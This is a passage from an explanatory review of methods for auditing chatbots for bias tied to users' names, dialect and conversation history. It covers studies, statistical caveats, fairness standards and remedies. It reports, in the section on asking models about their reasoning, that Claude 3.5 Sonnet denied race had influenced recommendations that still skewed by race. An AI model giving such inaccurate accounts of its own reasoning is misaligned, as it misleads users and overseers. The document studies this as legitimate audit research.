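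The smallest of these changes may not be due to the student's own name, because each prompt asked about several students at once and the scores could depend on who else was on the list. In another part of the same study, which left out the mixed names, the average for boys with fully Thai names was 1.6 points lower than in this part, a difference five times as large as the apparent benefit of a Western first name for Thai boys. Asking about one student at a time would avoid this problem.

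### Choosing names, languages and scripts

An international audit needs names that people from each country have checked. Translating an American list, or its racial categories, isn't enough. Local raters can say which region, religion, class and generation a name suggests, and they would notice that Mulato is an odd choice for a test of class. The names also need to suit the chatbot's users. A list of names popular on Facebook might work well for users in Mexico but not in China.

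Surnames are worth including where they indicate the identity being studied, but how well they do so can vary within a country. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.0 Flash could sort Indian names into four caste categories. It was right for 75.3% of names in land records from Bihar and 57.7% of the names of village heads in Rajasthan. Many names in Bihar include a caste surname such as Paswan, while those in Rajasthan seem to contain fewer clues. If an audit using surnames from Rajasthan found no effect of caste, the reason might only be that the names didn't signal caste to the model.

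Pawar and colleagues used only English because the language of a prompt is itself a strong clue to the user's background. This isolates the effect of the name, but a Korean user will often write in Korean, and results from English prompts may not apply there. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared 11 models in English and Mandarin. The average size of the gender effect was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while that of the race effect was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. An audit in only one of these languages would have underestimated one of the two effects by about half.

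A researcher can test in the users' own language and isolate the name's effect by calculating the adjusted rate separately for each language. If a model asked in Korean already suggests Korean food to everyone, the Korean no-name baseline will include this, and subtracting it leaves only what the name adds. That may be very little, because the model can already infer from the language most of what it would infer from the name. The researcher also needs to compare the judge with human raters in each language.

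Comparing bias scores between languages is riskier than comparing names within one. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten open models on stereotype questions in eight languages. Every model had a lower average score in every other language than in English. However, a question's score in English correlated only weakly with its score in translation (0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the question in English). The models were often reacting to different questions in different languages, so the lower averages may not mean that they were less biased.

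A user's name and request aren't always in the same script. Someone in Bangkok might write to a chatbot in Thai while their account shows their name in Latin letters. For Thai users, it would make sense to write the requests in Thai, test each name in both scripts, and compare both versions with the same no-name baseline.

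## Comparing names with other signals of identity

A chatbot can learn something about its user from the language of a request, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement such as "I'm a Black woman". An audit that used one of these cues instead of a name might reach a different conclusion about the same chatbot, which would weaken any claim that goes beyond names. If a name and a dialect both stand for race, and the model is reacting to race, both should reveal the same bias. Whether they do is a question of *construct validity*, or how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure.

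### Four cues for the same requests

For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues produced 14,440 first-person requests for advice about health, salaries and legal problems. In one, a user who has lost weight for no obvious reason asks whether to see a doctor. The model had to answer yes or no, or name a salary. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender, so the researchers treated any difference in answers between groups as bias.

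They sent the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 without a cue and with the four cues in the table, for a total of 14.8 million prompts.

| Cue | Example | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Memory entry: "User name is Tyrone" | Three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | Translations into African American English by GPT-5 nano, checked by a native speaker |
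| Conversation history | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power | 50 real conversations per group from each of two collections, PRISM and Community Alignment |
| Explicit statement | Memory entry: "User is a Black male" | 23 wordings |

For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The dialect cue had no White version, so they compared it with the original requests in standard English. They calculated this ratio for each of the nine pairs of task and model.

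In eight of the nine task-model pairs, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with ratios on either side of 1 and 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. Eight cues allow 28 comparisons, so some reversals would happen by chance, but only in about one task-model pair in ten if the intervals are accurate and the cues equally precise. The intervals may be too narrow for the conversation histories, since an unusual conversation affects the answers to thousands of requests.

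The racial gaps were mostly small, with every ratio between 0.92 and 1.08. The type of cue often mattered more than the race it signaled. In one subsample, GPT-5.2 answered yes to 72% of the health questions under one condition and 92% under another.

Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often the gap measured with a single cue differed in direction from the majority for the same task and model. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender (14 of 62). They conclude that an audit with one cue would misstate the direction of a gap in a quarter to a third of cases.

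That conclusion is a little too strong, because parity counted as a direction. If most cues favoured Black users and one showed no difference, that cue counted as disagreeing. The "majority" conclusion was also only the most common one, and sometimes fewer than half of the cues supported it. For GPT-5.2's health advice, five of the eight cues disagreed with it.

Names rarely differed from the majority of cues for race and never did for gender, whereas dialect differed in six of the nine pairs and conversation history in five. This is weaker evidence for names than it seems, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names and so helped determine the majority. Using a weighted average instead gave the same percentages, but that average probably favours names too, since they appeared in more than half of the prompts. A fairer comparison would give each type of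 cue equal weight.

### What a correlation of 0.99 means

The researchers also calculated how closely different cues agreed in the way they shifted answers from the no-cue baseline.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |
| Conversations from the two collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
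| Conversations and other types of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue, Black users | 0.49 |

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed testing construct validity by checking whether two ways of measuring the same trait agree more closely than one way of measuring two different traits. The cues fail this test, because different types of cue for the same race had an average correlation of 0.66, while the same type of cue for different races had an average correlation of 0.98.

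The near-perfect agreement between lists of names doesn't show that the lists measure race, because the method of calculation could produce a correlation of 0.99 even if names had no effect.

To see why, let e₀ be the random error in the measured answer to a request without a cue, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the averages for two lists of names. If the names do nothing, the measured shifts are e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀. Both contain e₀, so they rise and fall together. When e₁ and e₂ have the same variance, the correlation is

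Var(e₀) / [Var(e₀) + Var(e₁)].

The number of prompts implies that each run included one version of a request without a cue and 100 versions with names from one race's list. The variance of e₁ is then about a hundredth of the variance of e₀, so the correlation is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

The correlation for dialect needs a similar correction. Each request had only one version in African American English, so the measured shifts for dialect are much noisier than those for names. If neither dialect nor names had a real effect, their expected correlation would be about 0.70. The observed 0.49 is lower, which suggests that dialect has its own effect on answers, but comparing 0.49 with 0.99 exaggerates the difference between the two cues.

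Comparing the gaps between Black and White names that each list produces avoids this problem, because the baseline drops out.

### Does the model register the name?

Two cues might also give different results because the model detects only one of them. Tonneau and colleagues ran their recognition test on all four types of cue, and the table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

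| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Names from voter files | 11.2% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Names from mortgage data | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Names from a perception survey | 4.7% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Conversation history | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was least likely to recognise the names from the perception survey, such as Tyrone and Latoya, which people associate with Black Americans. It recognised the rarer names from the voter files, such as Jamarcus, much more often. Pretesting names on people is therefore a poor substitute for pretesting them on the model.

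The difference between how often a model answers "Black" for Black names and for White names is more informative than the rate for Black names alone. Llama answered "Black" for 11.5% of all prompts with Black names from the voter files, compared with about 1.8% of those with White names. For each of the other two lists, the figures were about 5% and 1.8%. The names affected Llama's answers, although it still usually answered "White".

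The wording of the question also affects how often models refuse and how accurate their labels are. Tonneau and colleagues told the models to make a best guess and to answer "Unknown" only if the text contained no demographic signal. Pipal and colleagues, who classified voters by full name, used a short instruction that asked only for a category. Every alternative wording that reduced refusals also made the labels less accurate. A refusal may therefore reflect caution, uncertainty about the name, or both, so researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

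Weak recognition can hide a bias. Let *r*(B) and *r*(W) be the shares of prompts with Black and White names in which the model takes the user to be Black, and let Δ be the effect of this on its answer. If names affect answers only in this way, the audit will measure a gap of

[*r*(B) − *r*(W)] × Δ.

If Llama recommended a doctor 10 percentage points less often to users it took to be Black, its recognition rates for the voter-file names would reduce the measured gap to about 1 point. With either of the other lists, the measured gap would be about 0.3 points, which a small audit would miss.

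A null result in a study that uses names may mean only that the model didn't infer race from them. The result is still reassuring for a user whose chatbot has no information about her except her name. But it is weak evidence of how the chatbot would treat her if her race were clear from something else.

### Inferred race and hidden inferences

Tonneau and colleagues found that the race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred a Black user instead of a White one, but only $238 higher when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine task-model pairs, all except GPT-5.2's health and legal advice.

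The apparent effect of inferred race fits the idea that models act on their own inferences, but some of it may come from prompts that openly stated the user's race, because the regression didn't include the type of cue. The sample sizes and recognition rates imply that about three quarters of GPT-5.2's correct "Black" answers, and nearly all of OLMo's, came from such prompts. Comparing recognised and unrecognised names from the same list would avoid this problem.

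OLMo's results also show that a cue can change answers without any sign that the model has inferred a group. OLMo never identified a Black user from dialect, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. For example, it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the request was in African American English. The wording itself may have caused these gaps.

A model may represent a user's identity without stating it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's internal activity. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that open models represent users' likely demographics when given cues such as names and occupations.

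Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared names with writing style. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for e-mails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one of which had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions like "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I". Requests in this style generally led to plainer and less formal drafts. Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made no significant difference to the complexity of the draft.

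A probe identified the gender of the name from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For writing style, the accuracy was 99%. Van Koevering and Field conclude that models encode the name but don't use it.

The evidence for this is incomplete because the drafts in the name experiment appear to come from GPT-4 rather than Llama. The probes also averaged activity over the whole prompt, which favours a style that runs through the prompt over a name that appears once. And a plain reply to a hesitant request may have nothing to do with gender.

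A probe can also pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained a probe to detect White patients from mentions of language and country. The probe became strongly associated with Russia and Eastern Europe because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data.

### Six cues and seven models

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared cues across a wider range of models and tasks. It tested GPT-4o mini and two models each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models gave advice on questions like those above, checked medical claims, judged who was at fault in personal conflicts and wrote about political issues.

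Users revealed their identity through a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or their own message. The other two cues were real conversations from PRISM and conversations written by a language model. The researchers collected about 10.5 million answers in total.

Correlations between the cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, well above most of those between different types of cue in the larger study. This is probably mainly because Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves instead of the shifts from a baseline. A model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a receptionist whichever cue the prompt contains, so answers can match closely even if the cues have quite different effects. For salary questions, every correlation was above 0.98.

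The cues led to very different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues divided the tasks into eight groups and tested each for differences by age, gender and ethnicity, making 24 comparisons per cue.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The single result for names could easily be due to chance. At the 1% level the researchers used, 24 independent tests have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Another cue produced the same pattern in only two of the nine cases where real conversations made a difference. For conflicts and political writing, stating users' race in the prompt reversed the usual difference between Black and White users in the conversations.

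Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement about the user as a request to take it into account. Doing so seems sensible for some questions. When the prompt stated the user's age, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, perhaps because the model assumed they had more experience.

The study used only five names and five conversations per group, and it didn't match the conversations by topic. One unusual conversation could therefore look like a difference between groups, so the figure for real conversations is less reliable than you would expect from millions of answers.

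### What real conversations add

Real conversations have a clear advantage over names because researchers can ask the people who wrote them how they identify. An audit can then examine self-reported rather than perceived identity. But the writers also differ in what they talk about, how they write and where they live.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by placing 8,011 PRISM conversations before questions about health, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. In some of these areas, the models' answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men.

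With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salary by gender or ethnicity was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also chose the health and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence was most likely to change the answer. Most of the Black participants in PRISM were from Africa, so the racial results are not a good guide to how the models treat Black Americans.

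*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the size of the gaps and what caused them. It used PRISM and 26,521 conversations from Community Alignment, with three models of up to 27 billion parameters. Where groups got significantly different salary recommendations, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, groups differed on at most about two questions in 50. Salary recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, so most of the variation had little to do with the groups.

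The models could not have relied much on accurate guesses about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven attributes of the people who wrote the PRISM conversations. It did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always choosing the most common group scored 73.2.

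Models may be better at inferring users' demographics when conversations contain obvious stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that models inferred demographics from stereotypical cues in synthetic conversations. An audit that uses synthetic conversations may therefore overstate how much a chatbot infers about real users.

The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users.

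| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added between $173 and $194 to the difference in recommended salary, while changing the group added between $4 and $25. Topics can still produce gaps between groups when people choose what to talk about. Younger PRISM users talked more about looking for work, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But accounting for topic reduced the small influence of demographic features by a median of only about 15%.

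Even the direction of a gap may differ between models. Kearney and colleagues used the same collection of conversations but found lower salary recommendations for older users. They used different models and controlled for gender and ethnicity, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Auditing with more than one cue

A researcher should first measure whether the model registers each cue. The pretest used for names also works for other cues. The researcher can compare the model's guesses across groups and with its guesses when there is no cue. If the model's internal activity is accessible, the researcher can use a probe to look for inferences that don't appear in the model's output. The researcher should train the probe on some names and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising them.

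Including an explicit statement of identity also helps check the task. If "I'm a Black woman" doesn't change the model's answers, the questions may leave too little room for them to vary. The explicit version doesn't measure the true bias, though, because stating race openly can itself change how a model responds.

The main audit needs at least two cues that real users supply. For an assistant with memory, a stored name and an earlier conversation are obvious choices. The researcher should use many conversations and match them by topic across groups. If the White users discuss luxury holidays and the Black users discuss job searches, the audit will mostly measure the effect of topic. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking what else each cue changes, such as the length and reading level of the prompt.

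Combining cues can help explain why a model treats two names differently. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest varying names and stated identity independently. Suppose a model recommends a lower salary for Lakisha than for Emily. A researcher could add "I'm a Black woman" to both requests. If the gap disappears, the model was probably using the names to infer race, although the mention of race could also have closed the gap by making the model more cautious. If the gap remains, the model may be reacting to class or to something else about the names.

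The results for each cue can then be read together with the recognition test.

| Does the model register the group? | Is there a gap? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model may be reacting to the perceived group, though other associations of the cue could also explain the gap |
| Yes | No | The perceived group has little effect on these answers |
| No sign of it | Yes | The model may be reacting to wording, topic or the name itself |
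| No sign of it | No | The cue has little effect here, but the audit says little about users whose group the model knows |

Researchers should report the gap for each cue separately, with its confidence interval and the cue's recognition rate, because an average across cues can hide a bias. If names lower Black users' salary recommendations by $300 and conversation histories raise them by $300, the average gap is zero even though both cues change the recommendations.

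Both of these conflicting results could be correct. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that we should expect such disagreement because cues differ in how explicit and informative they are. To work out the overall effect on Black users, researchers would also need to know how often the chatbot has each cue and how often it has several at once.

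## Deciding whether a difference is unfair or useful

An audit can show that a chatbot answers users named Lakisha and Emily differently, but not whether it should. Recommending different salaries for the same job is hard to defend, while different dinner suggestions may be harmless or even welcome. Before calling a difference biased, a researcher has to decide how the answers ought to vary, which depends on the request.

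| Request | Should the user's identity matter? | What would be a problem |
|---|---|---|
| "What salary should I ask for in this job?" | No | Any gap between names |
| "What should I cook tonight?" | Only if the user wants it to | A wrong guess, or a narrow set of stereotyped dishes |
| "Write a bedtime story" | There is no single right protagonist | A pattern over many stories, such as heroes for boys and helpers for girls |
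| "Do I need cervical screening?" | Yes, because it depends on the user's body | Relying on a name instead of asking |

Whether a difference is unfair or useful also depends on how the request is worded. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates descriptive questions, which ask about the world as it is, from normative ones, which depend on values, and uses this distinction to decide what counts as a correct answer in a fairness test. "What do women in this job earn?" is descriptive, and the correct answer may be that they earn less than men. "What should I ask for?" is normative, and a chatbot that bases its advice on the same pay gap helps to preserve it.

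Experts can help researchers sort the requests. According to Weeber and colleagues, doctors checked the medical questions in their audit to make sure the right answer didn't depend on the user's demographics. If a model answers yes to one user and no to another on the same question, at least one of them has received bad advice.

### Counterfactual fairness

For requests like the salary question, a natural standard is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the name-swap version has to compare probabilities:

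P(answer | request, Emily) = P(answer | request, Lakisha), for every possible answer.

A chatbot can treat two names differently even when its average advice is the same. For example, it might always tell Emily to ask for $70,000, but tell Lakisha to ask for $60,000 half the time and $80,000 the other half.

A name swap tests only a narrow form of counterfactual fairness. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying this standard must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Researchers who swap names consider a world in which the rest of the request stays exactly the same. But if Emily had grown up Black, she might have gone to a different university or phrased her question differently. A chatbot could pass the name-swap test and still give worse advice to people who mention a historically Black university.

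*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a related measure, the Unfairness Score, which is the fraction of people whose result would change if their demographic information changed. It counts changes in either direction, so a gain for one person doesn't cancel a loss for another, as it can in an average gap. A chatbot's answers can also change between tries with the same name. If advice to see a doctor differs between two names in 6% of requests, and between two tries with the same name in 5%, the name probably accounts for about one percentage point.

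### When identical answers are the wrong goal

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating every group the same. Treating every group the same can lead to clear mistakes. For example, US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious dress, so a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

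They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which required a distinction between groups, and tested ten models. Let *n* be the number of questions that require a distinction, *c* the number of those that the model answers correctly, and *w* the number of distinctions it draws where it should treat the groups alike. The two scores are

difference awareness = *c*/*n* and contextual awareness = *c*/(*c* + *w*).

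GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. The results show that a model can look fair on the usual tests because it ignores differences that matter. However, the questions name the groups openly, so they don't show how a chatbot should react to a user's name.

Identical answers can also favour whoever the model treats as its default user. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods in about 120,000 invented requests. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or interests, and some gave no cue. The recommendations for requests with no cue closely resembled those for White users. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that removing signs of identity removes the stereotypes but gives other users less suitable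 recommendations.

Part of this resemblance arises because most American universities have more White students than Black students. But in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of test. They added cultural references and other hints to conversations before asking for films to watch. Hints that the user was Black significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none. A company that made every answer match the no-name baseline might therefore give everyone the answers its model already gives White users. Similarly, identical dinner suggestions for Takashi and Fatma may reflect only the model's default cuisine.

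### Personalization or stereotype

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use a question about football to explain how a model can adapt to someone without being asked. A model that reads "What color is a football?" may infer from the spelling that the user is American and answer "brown". With "colour", it may describe a black and white ball. They call this implicit personalization, and suggest judging it by three questions:

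- Does the adapted answer do more good than the ordinary one, and for whom?
- Does using the person's background break a law, such as a ban on discrimination?
- Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and have users been told and asked for consent?

They consider the football answer good for the user, but they consider it bad to give lower-quality essays to people who write in a non-standard dialect. They conclude from their essay test that only one of seven models, Alpaca, showed a disparity. However, six of the seven showed one by their stated significance threshold, and the direction varied. The dialect versions also changed some of the tasks. One replaced an instruction to give specific reasons with "Why you say that?"

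The salary case is easy to decide with these questions, but the dinner case is harder. Suggesting sushi to Takashi because of his name is legal and may please him, but he never agreed to have his name used that way.

The case for adapting to names is that some users already get answers that suit them by default. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that ignoring identity can deny other users the same service. Pawar and colleagues accept that culturally familiar suggestions can feel like welcome personalization. Whether they help on average depends on how often the guess is right. Let *q* be the probability that a user wants the adapted answer, *b* the benefit if they do, and *h* the harm if they don't. Adapting helps on average when

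*q* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

If an unwanted suggestion does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, *q* must be above two thirds for suggestions to do more good than harm on average. Even when the guess about someone's background is accurate, *q* may be lower than that, because many people called Takashi don't want Japanese food tonight. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. People whose names misrepresent them will repeatedly get the wrong suggestions.

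The case against adapting is that it repeats stereotypes, sometimes in important decisions. Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of housing, where American banks and officials long kept minorities out of certain areas. A chatbot that steers Black users towards Black neighbourhoods could reinforce the resulting segregation. When only the dialect of the request varied, the models also tended to justify their recommendations by describing neighbourhoods as "foodie-friendly" to Asian users and "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users.

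One compromise is for the model to adapt its answers only when users have stated the relevant fact and want it used. Kantharuban and colleagues favour this and add that users should be told when their identity has influenced an answer. The compromise seems right for advice about health, money or housing, where a wrong guess can be harmful and hard to notice. A wrong guess does less damage in a dinner suggestion because the user can easily ask for something else.

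Models don't reliably follow this rule, though. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations to test whether models remember what users say about themselves. In some, a user stated a gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another gender. A probe of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. With Gemma 2 9B, the stereotypes also affected the answers, raising the share that mentioned the wrong gender by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the genders involved. The cues were interests rather than names, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name Ashley would override "I'm a man".

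Asking the model whether it used someone's identity doesn't solve the problem either. Kantharuban and colleagues asked after each recommendation whether race had influenced it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users that it had not, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to them were still 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no cue about identity.

Personalization can be poor even when users openly ask for it. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities tested. Researchers should therefore check the range of answers as well as whether the user wanted them adapted.

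### What users say they want

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. The users rated their comfort with 215 inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Some participants objected to wrong inferences, such as when the system treated one person's single request as a habit. Others objected even when the inference was right. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and limit who could use the right ones. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with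 the chatbot using them to improve its answers.

This suggests that many users would accept some adaptation if they could see and correct it. But the study wasn't about names, its participants were few and very familiar with AI, and they judged inferences rather than the answers a chatbot might base on them. A more direct test would show people called Takashi or Fatma two answers to their own question, one generated with their name and one without, and ask which they prefer before telling them which answer used their name.

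### Remedies and their costs

The surest way to stop a name from affecting an answer is to withhold it from the model. In an e-mail, the model could write a placeholder for ordinary software to replace with the user's name. This does little harm when the name is irrelevant. But the answer will still reflect the model's default culture, and the user's dialect, earlier conversations or a name in a pasted CV can still affect it.

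Telling the model to ignore identity is easy but unreliable. Yan and colleagues tried this in conversations that hinted at two aspects of identity, such as race and age. With Mistral 7B, the instruction moved the film recommendations closer to the stereotype in three of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested four instructions to be unbiased, which nearly always made models worse at recognising legitimate differences. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to draw distinctions where none were needed.

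OpenAI found less stereotyping with custom instructions than with memory. This is the best evidence on instructions that involves names, but OpenAI didn't test the hidden message separately.

Asking the user avoids a guess, but it adds a message and requires the user to give up some privacy. Asking for the relevant fact is usually better than asking which group the user belongs to. A chatbot planning dinner can ask what the user likes to eat without asking about ethnicity. A chatbot advising on cervical screening can ask whether the user has a cervix.

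A chatbot can offer several options instead of guessing what the user means or asking. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. Similarly, a chatbot asked for "ece" projects could offer some for engineers and some for small children. This makes answers longer, and someone still has to choose which options to include. Auditors should also check the order of the options, since the user's name may determine which comes first.

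Developers can also change the model itself. At OpenAI, stereotype scores after reinforcement learning were about a fifth of their previous level. Yan and colleagues tried a more targeted method. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with a cue and removed it while the model wrote its answer. With Qwen3 8B, this reduced the cues' influence by up to nine times as much as the instruction did. At the strongest setting, the tested models lost at most 2.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

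The method worked precisely in only three of 18 settings, where it significantly reduced the stereotyped films for one attribute without affecting those for the other. It might also remove useful behaviour, such as suggesting suitable films to a child. Neplenbroek and colleagues had similar trouble. They could steer a model towards the identity a user had stated, but when they steered it towards having no information about the user, its answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

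Abeliuk and colleagues consider this problem unsolved, because current methods can't distinguish a response to someone's status from a sensible response to their situation. Until they can, it makes sense to choose a remedy for each kind of request. A company could withhold names from salary advice, offer a range of dishes to everyone who asks about dinner, and have the chatbot ask for relevant details before giving medical advice that depends on the user's body. It should then repeat the audit, checking the quality of the answers as well as the gap between names, since a chatbot can close the gap by giving everyone worse advice.

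### Reporting one finding

Abeliuk and colleagues found a difference in tone in career advice for Chilean users, which can illustrate how to write up a result. The interval and the 63% figure below are calculated from their published effect size and the number of answers.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Does GPT-4o mini give more positive career advice to users with high-status Chilean names? |
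| Names | Agustina and Agustín, each with 30 high-status surnames; Nayareth and Byron, each with 29 low-status surnames |
| Placement | "Mi nombre es" and the full name, before three employment questions in Spanish |
| Size | Answers for high-status names were more positive by 0.48 standard deviations. A randomly chosen answer for a high-status name would be the more positive of a pair about 63% of the time |
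| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval is about 0.27 to 0.69 if the 354 answers are independent. It is too narrow for a claim about other names, because each class had only two first names |
| Other checks | Qwen-2.5 7B showed the opposite effect and Qwen-3.6 27B no significant one. Human raters checked the scores for helpfulness and technical language, but not those for positivity |
| Supported claim | GPT-4o mini's career advice was more positive for these high-status names than for these low-status names |
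| Unsupported claims | Poorer Chileans get worse career advice from GPT-4o mini; class alone caused the difference; other chatbots behave the same way |

GPT-4o mini's difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 324 comparisons by class, again assuming independent answers. Qwen-2.5's opposite result would not, so the evidence that the two models really differ in direction is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4o mini's effect.

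Whether the difference is unfair is a separate judgement. A user's class is a poor reason to make advice about a CV less encouraging, so this case is closer to the question about salary than the one about dinner. But a blunt warning about a weak CV may help more than praise. To find out whether the difference harms anyone, researchers would have to give both kinds of advice to job seekers and compare what they do with it.
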